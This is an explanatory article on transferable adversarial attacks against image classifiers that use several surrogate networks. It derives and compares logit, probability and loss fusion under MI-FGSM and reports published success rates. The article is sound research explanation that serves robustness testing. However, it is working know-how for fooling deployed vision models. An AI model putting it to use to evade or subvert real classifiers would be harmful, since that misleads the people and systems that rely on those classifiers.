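# How to combine several surrogate classifiers in a transferable adversarial attack

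## What is an attack on several surrogate classifiers?

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier gets it wrong, while a person still sees what it shows. Making one is easiest with access to the classifier's weights, because the attacker can use them to compute which way to change each pixel. An attacker without access can make the image using a different classifier whose weights are public, and hope that it fools the target classifier too. Researchers call the classifier used to make the image the *surrogate*, the target the *victim*, and the carrying over of the mistake from one to the other *transferability*.

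An attack on several surrogate classifiers alters one image to fool several stand-in networks at once, on the reasoning that an image that fools four different networks will probably fool a fifth. Each network produces its own set of outputs, and the attacker must use them all to find a single change to the image. There are several ways to do this, and some work better than others.

In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which is typical, the attacker has full access to the surrogates but doesn't query the victim while making the image. Attacks that repeatedly query the victim and adjust the image based on its answers are a separate field. Researchers who test defences also use transfer attacks, to measure how well a classifier resists an attacker who has never had access to it.

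### Scores, losses and budgets

A classifier turns an image $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The *cross-entropy loss* for the true label $y$ is $J(x,y) = -\log p_y$. If the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.14. Swapping the first two logits raises it to 2.14. In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, and so changes the image to raise the loss on the true label. In a *targeted* attack, which is much harder, the attacker wants one chosen wrong label $y^*$, and so changes the image to lower the loss on that label.

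The *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ limits how much each colour value of each pixel may change. Most papers in this area set it at 16/255, which allows a change of at most 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses the same value.

The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial images that the tested model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen label. Experimenters usually start from images that every model in the study classifies correctly, so that ordinary errors do not count as successes. In a *hold-out test*, they use all but one of a group of models to make the adversarial images, then test the images on the remaining model.

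### From one step to momentum

The basic method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which explains neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples by how linear the networks are. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The budget $\epsilon$ does not depend on the image's size, so the rise grows with $n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to notice one by one add up to a large change in the score.

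A real network is not a weighted sum, but over a short distance it behaves like one, with the gradient of the loss playing the part of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes one step and spends the whole budget on it:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value changes by the full $\epsilon$. For a targeted attack, the plus becomes a minus and $y^*$ replaces $y$.

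The gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide 16 pixel levels away. The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore divides the budget into $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

The clipping keeps the image within the budget around the original $x$. With the customary ten steps, $\alpha$ is 1.6/255.

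I-FGSM fools the network it runs on much more often than one-step FGSM does, but it fools other networks less often. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared the two attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, using images made on Inception v3, a standard network of the time. One-step FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and three other undefended networks on 25% to 28%. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time and the other three on only 16% to 23%. The researchers' explanation is that a single step underfits the surrogate, while greedy iteration overfits it, so the image comes to depend on peculiarities of that network's loss surface that other networks do not share.

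Their remedy was MI-FGSM, which steps along a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the method divides each by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to a running total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. When $\mu$ is zero, the method is the same as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues found that 1.0 worked best, which keeps every past gradient at full weight. The running total changes direction less between steps than a single gradient does, which helps the image get past the peculiar spots. The success rate on the other three networks rose to between 36% and 49%, without falling on Inception v3.

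The ordering still holds on newer models. Wang and colleagues made images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on twelve other models, including vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences. Across those twelve, their figures average 28.7% for FGSM, 21.7% for I-FGSM and 33.1% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM is far from the best single-surrogate attack today; the strongest gradient-based method in the same benchmark averages about 76%. It matters here because most experiments with several surrogates use it as the underlying attack.

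### Surrogates as training data

Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial image to training a model, an analogy that much of the later work relies on. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogates to the training examples, and the victim to the test set. An image that fools only its surrogates has overfitted. The usual remedy for overfitting is more training data, which here means more surrogates.

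Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into mathematics. Treat each classifier as a draw $\theta$ from a distribution of possible classifiers. What the attacker wants to raise is the expected loss over that whole distribution, $L_P(x)$. What the attacker can compute is the average loss over $N$ surrogates, $L_E(x)$. Let $x^*$ be the image within the budget with the highest $L_P$, and $\hat{x}$ the image with the highest $L_E$, which is the one the attack looks for. The shortfall splits into three parts:

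$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat{x}) = [L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)] + [L_E(x^*) - L_E(\hat{x})] + [L_E(\hat{x}) - L_P(\hat{x})]$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no image beats $\hat{x}$ on the surrogates. So the shortfall is at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ on any image, and anything that makes the surrogates' average a better estimate of the wider average tightens the guarantee. (Ten steps of MI-FGSM need not find the true maximum, so in practice the middle bracket can be positive after all.)

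The analogy between surrogates and training examples is imperfect. Learning theory usually assumes that training examples are drawn independently, but surrogates aren't independent because people train them on the same images, often with closely related designs. Yao and colleagues used a newer theorem that doesn't require independence, but it adds a term to the bound that grows as the surrogates become more dependent on one another. This suggests that adding a fourth ResNet helps less than adding a first transformer. They also ran experiments with small networks, in which they attacked a separately trained ResNet-18 with up to 18 surrogates, and the attack succeeded more often as they added surrogates.

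Using more surrogates also raises success on full-size networks. In tests by Dong and colleagues, images made with MI-FGSM on one of three undefended surrogates fooled Inception v3 between 54% and 70% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Images made on all three, with their logits averaged, fooled it 87.9% of the time. In the 2026 benchmark, going from one surrogate to four raised success against a plain vision transformer from 14.5% to 32.2%, although none of the four was a transformer.

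Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested larger numbers of surrogates in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*. With MI-FGSM and averaged logits, the mean success rate over eight victims rose from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with twenty, using five times the computing time and memory. The gains shrank as more surrogates were added.

Choosing surrogates from different families also helps, but how much depends on which single family the mixture is compared with. Yang and colleagues compared four surrogates from one family with four from different families. Against a vision transformer, the mixed set reached 59.2%, only slightly more than four DenseNets (58.3%) but much more than four VGGs (45.4%).

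### Liu and colleagues, and the first targeted transfer

The idea of attacking several surrogates together goes back to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). Earlier work had shown that adversarial images transfer, but mostly on small datasets of digits and tiny pictures, and mostly without a target label. Liu and colleagues used five networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 images that all five networks classified correctly and, for each image, chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one.

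Untargeted images made with one surrogate transferred fairly well, but targeted images hardly transferred. The surrogate assigned the chosen label to every targeted image, while the other four networks did so for between 0% and 4% of them. A larger distortion did not help.

They then ran a hold-out test, making each image on four of the networks and trying it on the fifth. The share of images that received the chosen label was:

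| Network left out | Highest rate from any one surrogate | Rate from the other four together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The images made on four networks had an average distortion (root mean square) of about 30 pixel levels, against about 23 for those made on one. Extra distortion had not helped with single surrogates, so it probably explains little of the jump between the two columns. Both distortions are far larger than the 16-level budget now allows, so the percentages can't be compared with recent ones. Each ResNet had two other ResNets among its surrogates, which made it easier to fool, while GoogLeNet had no related network in the set and was the hardest to fool.

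In the untargeted version, attacks on four surrogates distorted the images less than attacks on one (about 17 levels compared with 23), and the left-out network still classified at most 6% of the images correctly. With single surrogates, that accuracy ranged from 5% to 39%.

The objective printed in the 2016 paper by Liu and colleagues is probability fusion, because it takes the logarithm of a weighted sum of the surrogates' softmax outputs. Dong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) also say the method averages predicted probabilities, but Yang and colleagues say it averages losses.

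The description of the experiments makes this less clear. At each iteration, Liu and colleagues computed a separate update for each surrogate with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, then summed the four updates and added the total to the image. If each update came from that surrogate's own loss, the experiments used something closer to loss fusion than to the printed formula, which may explain the other attribution. The famous targeted result is therefore good evidence that using several surrogates works, but weak evidence for probability fusion in particular.

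### Where the surrogates can be merged

To compute each step, an attack runs the image through a surrogate to get logits, then calculates the probabilities, the loss, the gradient and finally the step itself. An attacker can combine the surrogates at any of these five stages.

| Point of merging | What the attacker combines | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | raw class scores, followed by one softmax and one loss | logit fusion |
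| Probabilities | softmax outputs, followed by one logarithm | probability fusion, or "ensemble in predictions" |
| Losses | each surrogate's own cross-entropy | loss fusion |
| Gradients | each surrogate's gradient, after some adjustment | varies by method |
| Successive steps | different surrogates at different steps | sequential attack, "longitudinal" or "longitude" |

The gradient row includes the words "after some adjustment" because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so averaging the surrogates' raw gradients is the same as loss fusion. Merging gradients is a separate method only when the attacker first changes each one, such as by rescaling it, as Liu and colleagues did with Adam, or by removing the parts on which the surrogates disagree.

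In its simplest form, merging over successive steps uses one surrogate at each step. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on unseen models, lists it mainly as a way to save computation. With MI-FGSM, it also combines the surrogates, because the running sum $g_t$ carries every earlier surrogate's gradient into the current step. Yang and colleagues drew four surrogates at random from a pool of twenty at each step and averaged their logits. This attack had a mean success rate of 88.4%, compared with 72.6% for a fixed four, which used about the same computation per step, and 93.2% for all twenty at every step.

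## How do logit, probability and loss averaging differ mathematically?

Logit fusion averages the surrogates' outputs before softmax, probability fusion averages them after softmax but before the logarithm, and loss fusion averages them after both. Softmax and the logarithm are nonlinear, so the point at which the outputs are averaged changes the value of the loss. More importantly, it changes which surrogate the next attack step mostly works against.

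Wang and colleagues credit logit and loss fusion to Dong and colleagues, who compared them with probability fusion in their paper on MI-FGSM.

### The three objectives

Suppose there are $K$ surrogates, and surrogate $k$ has logits $z_k$ and probabilities $p_k$. Write $p_{k,y}$ for the probability that surrogate $k$ gives the true label $y$, and $w_k$ for the surrogate's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The objectives for loss fusion, probability fusion and logit fusion are then:

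$$J_{loss} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

$$J_{prob} = -\log \sum_k w_k \, p_{k,y}$$

$$J_{logit} = -\log q_y, \qquad q = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

An untargeted attack raises the chosen objective, while a targeted one puts $y^*$ in place of $y$ and lowers it.

Most experimenters set every weight to $1/K$. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), for instance, averages the logits of two surrogates with equal weights. The formula in a paper's background section may differ from the objective used in its experiments, so the latter is worth checking. Yang and colleagues give the formula for loss fusion in their background material but use logit fusion in their own method because they consider it simple and effective.

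The three objectives are easier to compare as kinds of mean. Undoing the logarithm in $J_{prob}$ gives the ordinary, arithmetic mean of the true-class probabilities. Undoing it in $J_{loss}$ gives their geometric mean, in which the probabilities are multiplied together instead of added. Logit fusion also uses a geometric mean, but takes it for every class and then rescales the results to add up to one:

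$$q_c = \frac{\prod_k p_{k,c}^{\,w_k}}{\sum_i \prod_k p_{k,i}^{\,w_k}}$$

This holds because a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for all of that surrogate's classes, and the constants cancel. Dong and colleagues say they prefer logits because these capture the logarithmic relationships between the predicted probabilities. The formula above makes that reason precise, but it doesn't explain why the images should transfer better.

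Loss fusion and logit fusion differ only in this rescaling. It makes logit fusion depend on the individual probabilities of the wrong classes, while loss fusion and probability fusion depend only on the total for each surrogate.

### Each surrogate's part of the gradient

An attack needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this is a sum with one term per surrogate:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k G_k^{\top} \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}$$

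Here $G_k$ is the table of derivatives of surrogate $k$'s logits with respect to the pixels. It depends on the network and the image but not on the fusion rule, so the three rules differ only in $\partial J / \partial z_k$.

The derivation needs one fact about softmax. Raising logit $j$ changes the probability of class $y$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_{k,y}}{\partial z_{k,j}} = p_{k,y}\,(I_{jy} - p_{k,j})$$

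where $I_{jy}$ is 1 if $j = y$ and 0 otherwise.

For loss fusion, only the term $-w_k \log p_{k,y}$ involves surrogate $k$. Its derivative is $-w_k / p_{k,y}$ times the expression above. The $p_{k,y}$ cancels, and with $e_y$ for the vector that has a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere, the result is:

$$\frac{\partial J_{loss}}{\partial z_k} = w_k\,(p_k - e_y)$$

In probability fusion the logarithm acts on the whole sum, so the division is by $\sum_j w_j p_{j,y}$ and the $p_{k,y}$ no longer cancels:

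$$\frac{\partial J_{prob}}{\partial z_k} = s_k\,(p_k - e_y), \qquad s_k = \frac{w_k\,p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_{j,y}}$$

The bracketed term is the same as in loss fusion, but its weight is now $s_k$, surrogate $k$'s share of the averaged true-class probability.

For logit fusion, write the loss as $\log \sum_c e^{\bar z_c} - \bar z_y$, where $\bar z$ is the averaged logit vector. Its derivative with respect to $\bar z$ is $q - e_y$, and $\bar z$ changes by $w_k$ for each unit of change in $z_k$:

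$$\frac{\partial J_{logit}}{\partial z_k} = w_k\,(q - e_y)$$

With equal weights this vector is the same for every surrogate. The pixel gradients still differ, because each network has its own $G_k$.

The same formulas appear outside attack research, in work on training several networks together. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) derives the probability-fusion gradient step by step, and *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration* (2023) describes the same scaling by share of true-class probability. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) gives all three gradients for equal weights. It also corrects a claim in the main text of the 2015 paper that any averaging layer gives every network an identical gradient. The gradients with respect to each network's logits are identical when logits are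 averaged, but not when probabilities are averaged.

The bracketed term $p_k - e_y$ measures how far a surrogate's prediction is from the true label. Its true-class entry is $-(1 - p_{k,y})$, and its other entries add up to $1 - p_{k,y}$. The term is therefore close to zero when the surrogate gives the true class a probability near 1, and close to its maximum size when that probability is near 0.

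### A worked example

Partway through an untargeted attack with two classes and two equally weighted surrogates, surrogate A might give the true class a probability of 0.01 and surrogate B a probability of 0.90. The image already fools A but does not yet fool B.

With two classes, the attack's objective depends only on each surrogate's margin, which is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. The derivative of the objective with respect to a surrogate's margin measures how much weight the attack gives that surrogate.

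Suppose there are two classes, and equally weighted surrogates A and B give the true class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90. In loss fusion, the pull on each surrogate is $w_k(1 - p_{k,y})$, which is $0.5 \times 0.99$ for A and $0.5 \times 0.10$ for B. Probability fusion replaces the equal weights with each surrogate's share of the total true-class probability, so the pull is $(0.01/0.91) \times 0.99$ for A and $(0.90/0.91) \times 0.10$ for B. Logit fusion averages the logits first. The wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's by $\log 99 = 4.60$ in A and $-\log 9 = -2.20$ in B, for a mean margin of 1.20. Softmax converts this margin to a true-class probability $q_y$ of 0.232, so the pull on each surrogate is $0.5 \times 0.768$.

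| | Value of the objective | Pull on A (already fooled) | Pull on B (not yet fooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss fusion | 2.36 | 0.495 | 0.050 |
| Probability fusion | 0.79 | 0.011 | 0.099 |
| Logit fusion | 1.46 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

MI-FGSM normalises the gradient at each step, so only the ratio between the pulls affects the finished image. Loss fusion pulls about ten times harder on A than on B, even though there is nothing left to gain on A. Probability fusion pulls nine times harder on B than on A, and logit fusion pulls equally on both.

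The weighting in loss fusion is self-reinforcing. As an untargeted attack starts to fool a surrogate, $1 - p_{k,y}$ grows and so does that surrogate's contribution to the gradient, while a surrogate that stays confident in the true class contributes almost nothing.

Probability fusion only partly corrects this. With equal weights, the pull on surrogate $k$ is proportional to $p_{k,y}(1 - p_{k,y})$, which is largest at 0.5 and falls towards zero on both sides. If B gave the true class 0.999 instead of 0.90, the pull on A would be about ten times the pull on B under probability fusion, and 990 times under loss fusion. The share $s_k$ gives more weight to the surrogate that still classifies the image correctly, but if that surrogate is very confident, its bracket is too small for the share to make up for it.

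The same thing happens at the start of an attack, when every surrogate is right. Suppose the true-class probabilities are 0.999 and 0.90. The ratio of pulls is 1 to 100 under loss fusion and 1 to 90 under probability fusion, so both rules act almost entirely on the less confident surrogate. Under logit fusion the ratio is still 1 to 1. Logit fusion therefore differs from the other two rules even when the surrogates agree on the label, which is easy to miss because descriptions of the three rules tend to concentrate on surrogates that disagree.

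*Strength in Numbers* (2018), which tests groups of networks as a defence, warns that softmax inside each network can saturate before averaging and hide the gradient, which would make a defence look stronger than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran attacks that optimised the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, without softmax.

### Why the average loss is never the smallest

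In the table above, loss fusion has the highest value. This is always so, apart from ties:

$$J_{prob} \le J_{loss} \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{logit} \le J_{loss}$$

Both follow from Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. A convex function has a graph that curves upwards, like a bowl.

For probability fusion, the convex function is $-\log$. Applying it to the average of the $p_{k,y}$ gives $J_{prob}$, and averaging the individual values $-\log p_{k,y}$ gives $J_{loss}$.

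For logit fusion, the function is the cross-entropy loss, viewed as a function of the logits:

$$J(z) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c} - z_y$$

The second term is linear, so it adds no curvature. Along any straight line $z + tv$ in logit space, the second derivative of the first term with respect to $t$ is the variance of the entries of $v$, weighted by the softmax probabilities. A variance is never negative, so $J$ is convex. Applying $J$ to the averaged logits gives $J_{logit}$, and averaging the values of $J$ for each model's logits gives $J_{loss}$.

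Either $J_{prob}$ or $J_{logit}$ can be larger. In the worked example, $J_{logit}$ is larger. If the true-class probabilities are 0.60 and 0.99 instead, $J_{logit}$ is 0.08 and $J_{prob}$ is 0.23.

Jeffares and colleagues also give the exact size of the gap for logit fusion:

$$J_{loss} - J_{logit} = \sum_k w_k \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_k)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The right-hand side therefore measures how much the surrogates disagree with their fused prediction. In the worked example it is 0.89.

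Rearranging the identity shows that $J_{logit}$ is the average loss minus the disagreement. An untargeted attack can therefore increase $J_{logit}$ both by raising the average loss and by reducing the disagreement between the surrogates' outputs. Loss fusion has no disagreement term.

This can matter a good deal when there are more than two classes. Suppose two surrogates each give the true class 0.10, but one gives 0.899 to "fox" and 0.001 to "wolf", and the other does the reverse. Both misclassify the image. The geometric mean is 0.10 for the true class and only about 0.03 for each wrong class, so after rescaling the fused model gives the true class 0.63 and still classifies the image correctly. The logit-fusion attack therefore continues until the surrogates favour a common wrong label, whereas the other two objectives are already 2.30, the loss for a true-class probability of 0.10. A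 shared mistake could plausibly transfer to other networks better than two unrelated ones, but this doesn't follow from the algebra.

### Why the roles swap in a targeted attack

An attacker usually wants to fool every surrogate and uses the fused objective as a proxy for that goal. How well the proxy works depends on whether the attack maximizes or minimizes it.

An untargeted attack raises the objective. If either of the other objectives reaches a given level, the inequalities guarantee that $J_{loss}$ has reached it too, but the reverse isn't true, so average loss is the weakest of the three tests. With four equally weighted surrogates, for example, $J_{loss}$ reaches 3 if one surrogate has a loss of 12 and the other three have losses near zero, even though the image has fooled only one of them. If $J_{prob}$ reaches 3, the mean true-class probability is 0.05, so no surrogate can give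 the true class a probability above 0.20.

Probability fusion is strict here because its loss is a soft minimum of the surrogates' losses. If $J_k$ is surrogate $k$'s own loss, then $J_{prob} = -\log \sum_k w_k e^{-J_k}$, and the smallest losses dominate the sum. With equal weights, $J_{prob}$ exceeds the smallest individual loss by at most $\log K$, so an attack can't raise it much further without raising the loss of the surrogate that is hardest to fool.

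A targeted attack lowers the objective, which reverses the comparison. If $J_{loss}$ falls below some level, the other two objectives must be below it too, so average loss is now the strictest test. Surrogate $k$'s loss is at most $J_{loss}/w_k$. If the average loss over four equally weighted surrogates is 0.1, each surrogate's loss is at most 0.4, so each gives the target label a probability of at least 0.67.

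The worked example shows the change if 0.01 and 0.90 are now the probabilities that A and B give to the attacker's target label. The image has then fooled B but not A. The pulls have the same sizes as before but the opposite direction. Loss fusion pulls with 0.495 on A, the surrogate that the image has yet to fool. Probability fusion pulls with 0.099 on B and 0.011 on A, so it mostly raises a target probability that is already high.

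$J_{prob}$ is a soft minimum of the surrogates' losses, so making one loss small brings it most of the way down. Once one surrogate out of four is certain of the target, $J_{prob}$ can't be above 1.39, whatever the other three predict. It comes close to zero only if all four give the target a high probability, but the gradient does little to raise the probabilities that are still low, and a ten-step attack may well end before they rise.

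The imbalance is greatest at the start of the attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) found that, in a test with DenseNet-121 as the victim, the target labels from a widely used 2017 competition began with an average probability of about nine in a million. Suppose one surrogate gives the target a probability of one in 100,000 and another gives it one in 1,000. Both brackets are almost full size, but probability fusion puts 99% of the weight on the second surrogate. Loss fusion and logit fusion both weight the two surrogates about equally, so they hardly differ at this stage.

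Lee and colleagues noticed the same effect in training, which also lowers a loss. When they trained networks on their averaged probabilities, the networks that gave the correct class a low probability received only small gradients. They also note that multiplying very small probabilities can produce numbers too small for the computer to store. An attack can avoid much of this numerical problem by calculating the objective from log-probabilities, but the networks are still weighted unevenly.

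Logit fusion has a weakness in targeted attacks, because $J_{logit}$ equals the average loss minus the disagreement and can therefore be lowered by increasing disagreement. Jeffares and colleagues found that networks trained together on a fused loss shift their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the average. In their ImageNet test, five ResNet-18s trained this way reached 62.7% accuracy as a group, while five trained separately reached 68.1%. The surrogates in an attack have fixed weights and only the pixels change, which leaves far less room for such cancellation. The loss still favors disagreement, though, so a result for untargeted logit fusion may not hold for targeted attacks.

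### Where logit fusion breaks down

#### Logit scale

Differences in scale between surrogates can harm logit averaging, but differences in offset don't, because softmax output doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a surrogate's logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten never changes which label has the highest logit, so equally accurate networks can have logits of very different sizes. Lee and colleagues point out that averaging scores assumes that the networks' scores have similar relative magnitudes, while averaging probabilities does not.

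Suppose surrogate $k$'s logits are $c_k u_k$, where $u_k$ is on a common scale and $c_k$ is the surrogate's own scale factor. The fused logits are then $\sum_k w_k c_k u_k$. The scale and the weight appear only as a product, so a surrogate with logits three times as large counts three times as much, even if all the weights are $1/K$.

In an example with four surrogates and two classes, one surrogate has a margin of 40 in favour of the wrong class, and the other three have margins of 10 in favour of the true class. The mean margin is $(40 - 30)/4 = 2.5$ towards the wrong class, so the fused model gives the true class a probability of only 0.08, even though three of the four surrogates still give it more than 0.9999. Probability fusion avoids this error because the mean true-class probability is 0.75. Loss fusion does worse than logit fusion because its objective, the mean loss, has already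 reached 10.

Scale also affects the other two rules through $G_k$, because larger logits usually change faster as the pixels change. In a targeted attack with loss fusion, this effect tends to correct itself, because once a surrogate gives the target a high probability, its bracket shrinks and so does its contribution to the gradient. Under logit fusion, the bracket depends on the fused prediction, so a surrogate with large logits keeps contributing until the fused model gives the target a high probability.

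#### A fused model that no surrogate matches

The fused model can get an image wrong while one of its members gets it right. In the first worked example, $q_y$ is 0.232, so the fused model misclassifies the image, while B still assigns 90% probability to the right class. In the fox and wolf example, both members misclassify the image but the fused model does not. An attacker who stops when the fused prediction changes may therefore stop too early or too late. Checking each surrogate separately adds almost no computation, because the attack already has all their logits.

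#### Label sets

Logit averaging works class by class, so every surrogate must have the same classes in the same order. Probability averaging needs only the probability that each surrogate gives to the true or target label. Loss averaging needs only a loss from each surrogate, so the surrogates don't have to be classifiers. Cai and colleagues (2022) call it the most generic of the three approaches and note that it also works for object detectors.

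The scale problem returns in another form when the surrogates are dissimilar models. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, attacked two object detectors together and found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights and a perturbation budget of 10/255, their targeted images fooled YOLOv3 91.5% of the time and Faster R-CNN 27.9%. When they weighted each loss in inverse proportion to its size, the figures were 85.7% and 71.1%. Differences in scale are less of a problem for classifiers that all use cross-entropy, because the gradient of each loss with respect to its surrogate's logits, $p_k - e_y$, is bounded.

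#### Other losses

The gradients above are for cross-entropy, but Cai and colleagues (2022) mainly use a margin loss. For a targeted attack, this loss is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit, clipped below at a floor. Above that floor, its slope doesn't shrink as a surrogate becomes more confident. If the same class has the highest non-target logit in every surrogate and no surrogate has reached the floor, the average of the margins equals the margin of the averaged logits, so loss fusion and logit fusion give the same gradient. Comparing the two rules under a margin loss is therefore weak evidence about how they compare under cross-entropy.

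### A published gradient analysis with an error

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) also derives these gradients in an appendix and uses them to rank the rules. Its formula for loss fusion is correct apart from a constant factor that makes no difference, but the other two formulas are wrong.

For logit fusion, they give the bracket as the mean of the surrogates' softmax outputs minus $e_y$, but it should be the softmax of the mean logits, $q$, minus $e_y$. The error may come from their printed objective, which takes the logarithm of a weighted sum of the outputs for both logits and probabilities. This omits the softmax that logit fusion needs. A weighted sum of logits can be negative, so it may not have a real logarithm.

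The published and correct formulas agree when the surrogates give the same probabilities. In the worked example, the mean of the softmax outputs for the true class is 0.455, so the published formula gives a bracket of 0.545 instead of 0.768. With true-class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.90, its bracket is almost five times too large. If there are only two classes, the error affects only the gradient's size, and MI-FGSM removes a common scale factor. With more classes, the direction can also be wrong, because arithmetic and geometric means divide the probability differently among the wrong labels.

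For probability fusion, the published formula multiplies the same averaged bracket by $(1 - p_{k,c})\,p_{k,c}$. It omits the division by the averaged true-class probability and each logit's effect on the other classes' probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of a surrogate's logits doesn't change its probabilities, so the entries of a correct gradient with respect to those logits must add up to zero. But if identical surrogates give three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class is the true one, the entries of the published formula add up to −0.03.

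The formula does get the relative pulls for the true class right when the weights are equal, because its pull and the correct one are both proportional to $p_{k,y}(1 - p_{k,y})$. In the two-class example, it gives the correct ratio of 1 to 9 between A and B.

The correction affects Zhang and colleagues' conclusions differently. They correctly observe that under logit and probability fusion each surrogate's gradient depends on the other surrogates' outputs, while under loss fusion it depends only on its own. Jeffares and colleagues reach the same result. Zhang and colleagues also claim that this dependence improves transfer, but that is a hypothesis. In a targeted attack with probability fusion, the dependence gives little weight in the gradient to surrogates that still assign the target class a low probability.

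Their argument about gradient strength is wrong. They claim that logit fusion has a much stronger gradient than both alternatives, and that it must be stronger than probability fusion because $(1 - p_{k,c})\,p_{k,c}$ is below one. With equal weights, probability fusion multiplies each network's pull under loss fusion by $K s_k$, which Lee and colleagues show can lie anywhere between 0 and the number of networks. In the worked example, this doubles B's pull. Logit fusion has the weakest gradient at the start of an untargeted attack with true-class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.90, where the pulls add up to 0.010, compared with 0.048 for probability fusion and 0.051 for loss fusion.

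Even a correct ordering by strength would predict little, because a constant factor in the gradient cancels in MI-FGSM. The momentum algorithms that Zhang and colleagues print do not normalise each gradient, so steps with larger gradients count for more in the running sum, but a factor common to all steps still cancels.

They conclude that sequential attacks are the most efficient, followed by logit, probability and loss fusion. They argue separately that attacking one surrogate at a time works better when there are few steps, so the errors in the formulas don't affect the ranking of sequential attacks. The algebra doesn't support the order of the other three, which depends entirely on measured success rates. Those measurements may still be sound, because attack programs normally compute gradients automatically from the objective rather than from a formula derived by hand.

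## Which kind of averaging fools unseen models most often?

Two experiments, one by Dong and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, compare all three kinds of averaging, and logit fusion fools unseen models most often in both. It leads loss fusion by about six points in the older experiment and by nine or ten in the newer one. Both experiments use untargeted attacks, and all their surrogates are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. There is much less evidence for targeted attacks and for transformer surrogates.

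### The founding comparison

Dong and colleagues used four ImageNet networks and 1,000 images that all of them classified correctly. They made each adversarial image on three of the networks, with equal weights and a budget of 16/255, and tested it on the fourth. With ten steps of MI-FGSM, the success rates on the network left out were:

| Network left out | Logit fusion | Probability fusion | Loss fusion |
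|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| Mean | 78.8% | 75.4% | 72.6% |

With 1,000 images, each rate has a standard error of between 1 and 1.5 points, so the narrowest lead, 2.6 points, would be weak evidence on its own. But the researchers also ran the comparison with FGSM and I-FGSM, and logit fusion came first in all 12 hold-out tests. The tests are not independent, because they share images and networks, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a consistent result. Probability fusion beat loss fusion in 11 of the 12 tests. Loss fusion led by 0.4 points in the other, which used I-FGSM and left out Inception v3.

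Logit fusion was also almost always better at fooling the surrogates themselves, though Dong and colleagues describe it as consistently better. When ResNet-152 was left out, probability fusion fooled the surrogates on 99.8% of images and logit fusion on 99.6%, and I-FGSM gave a similar result.

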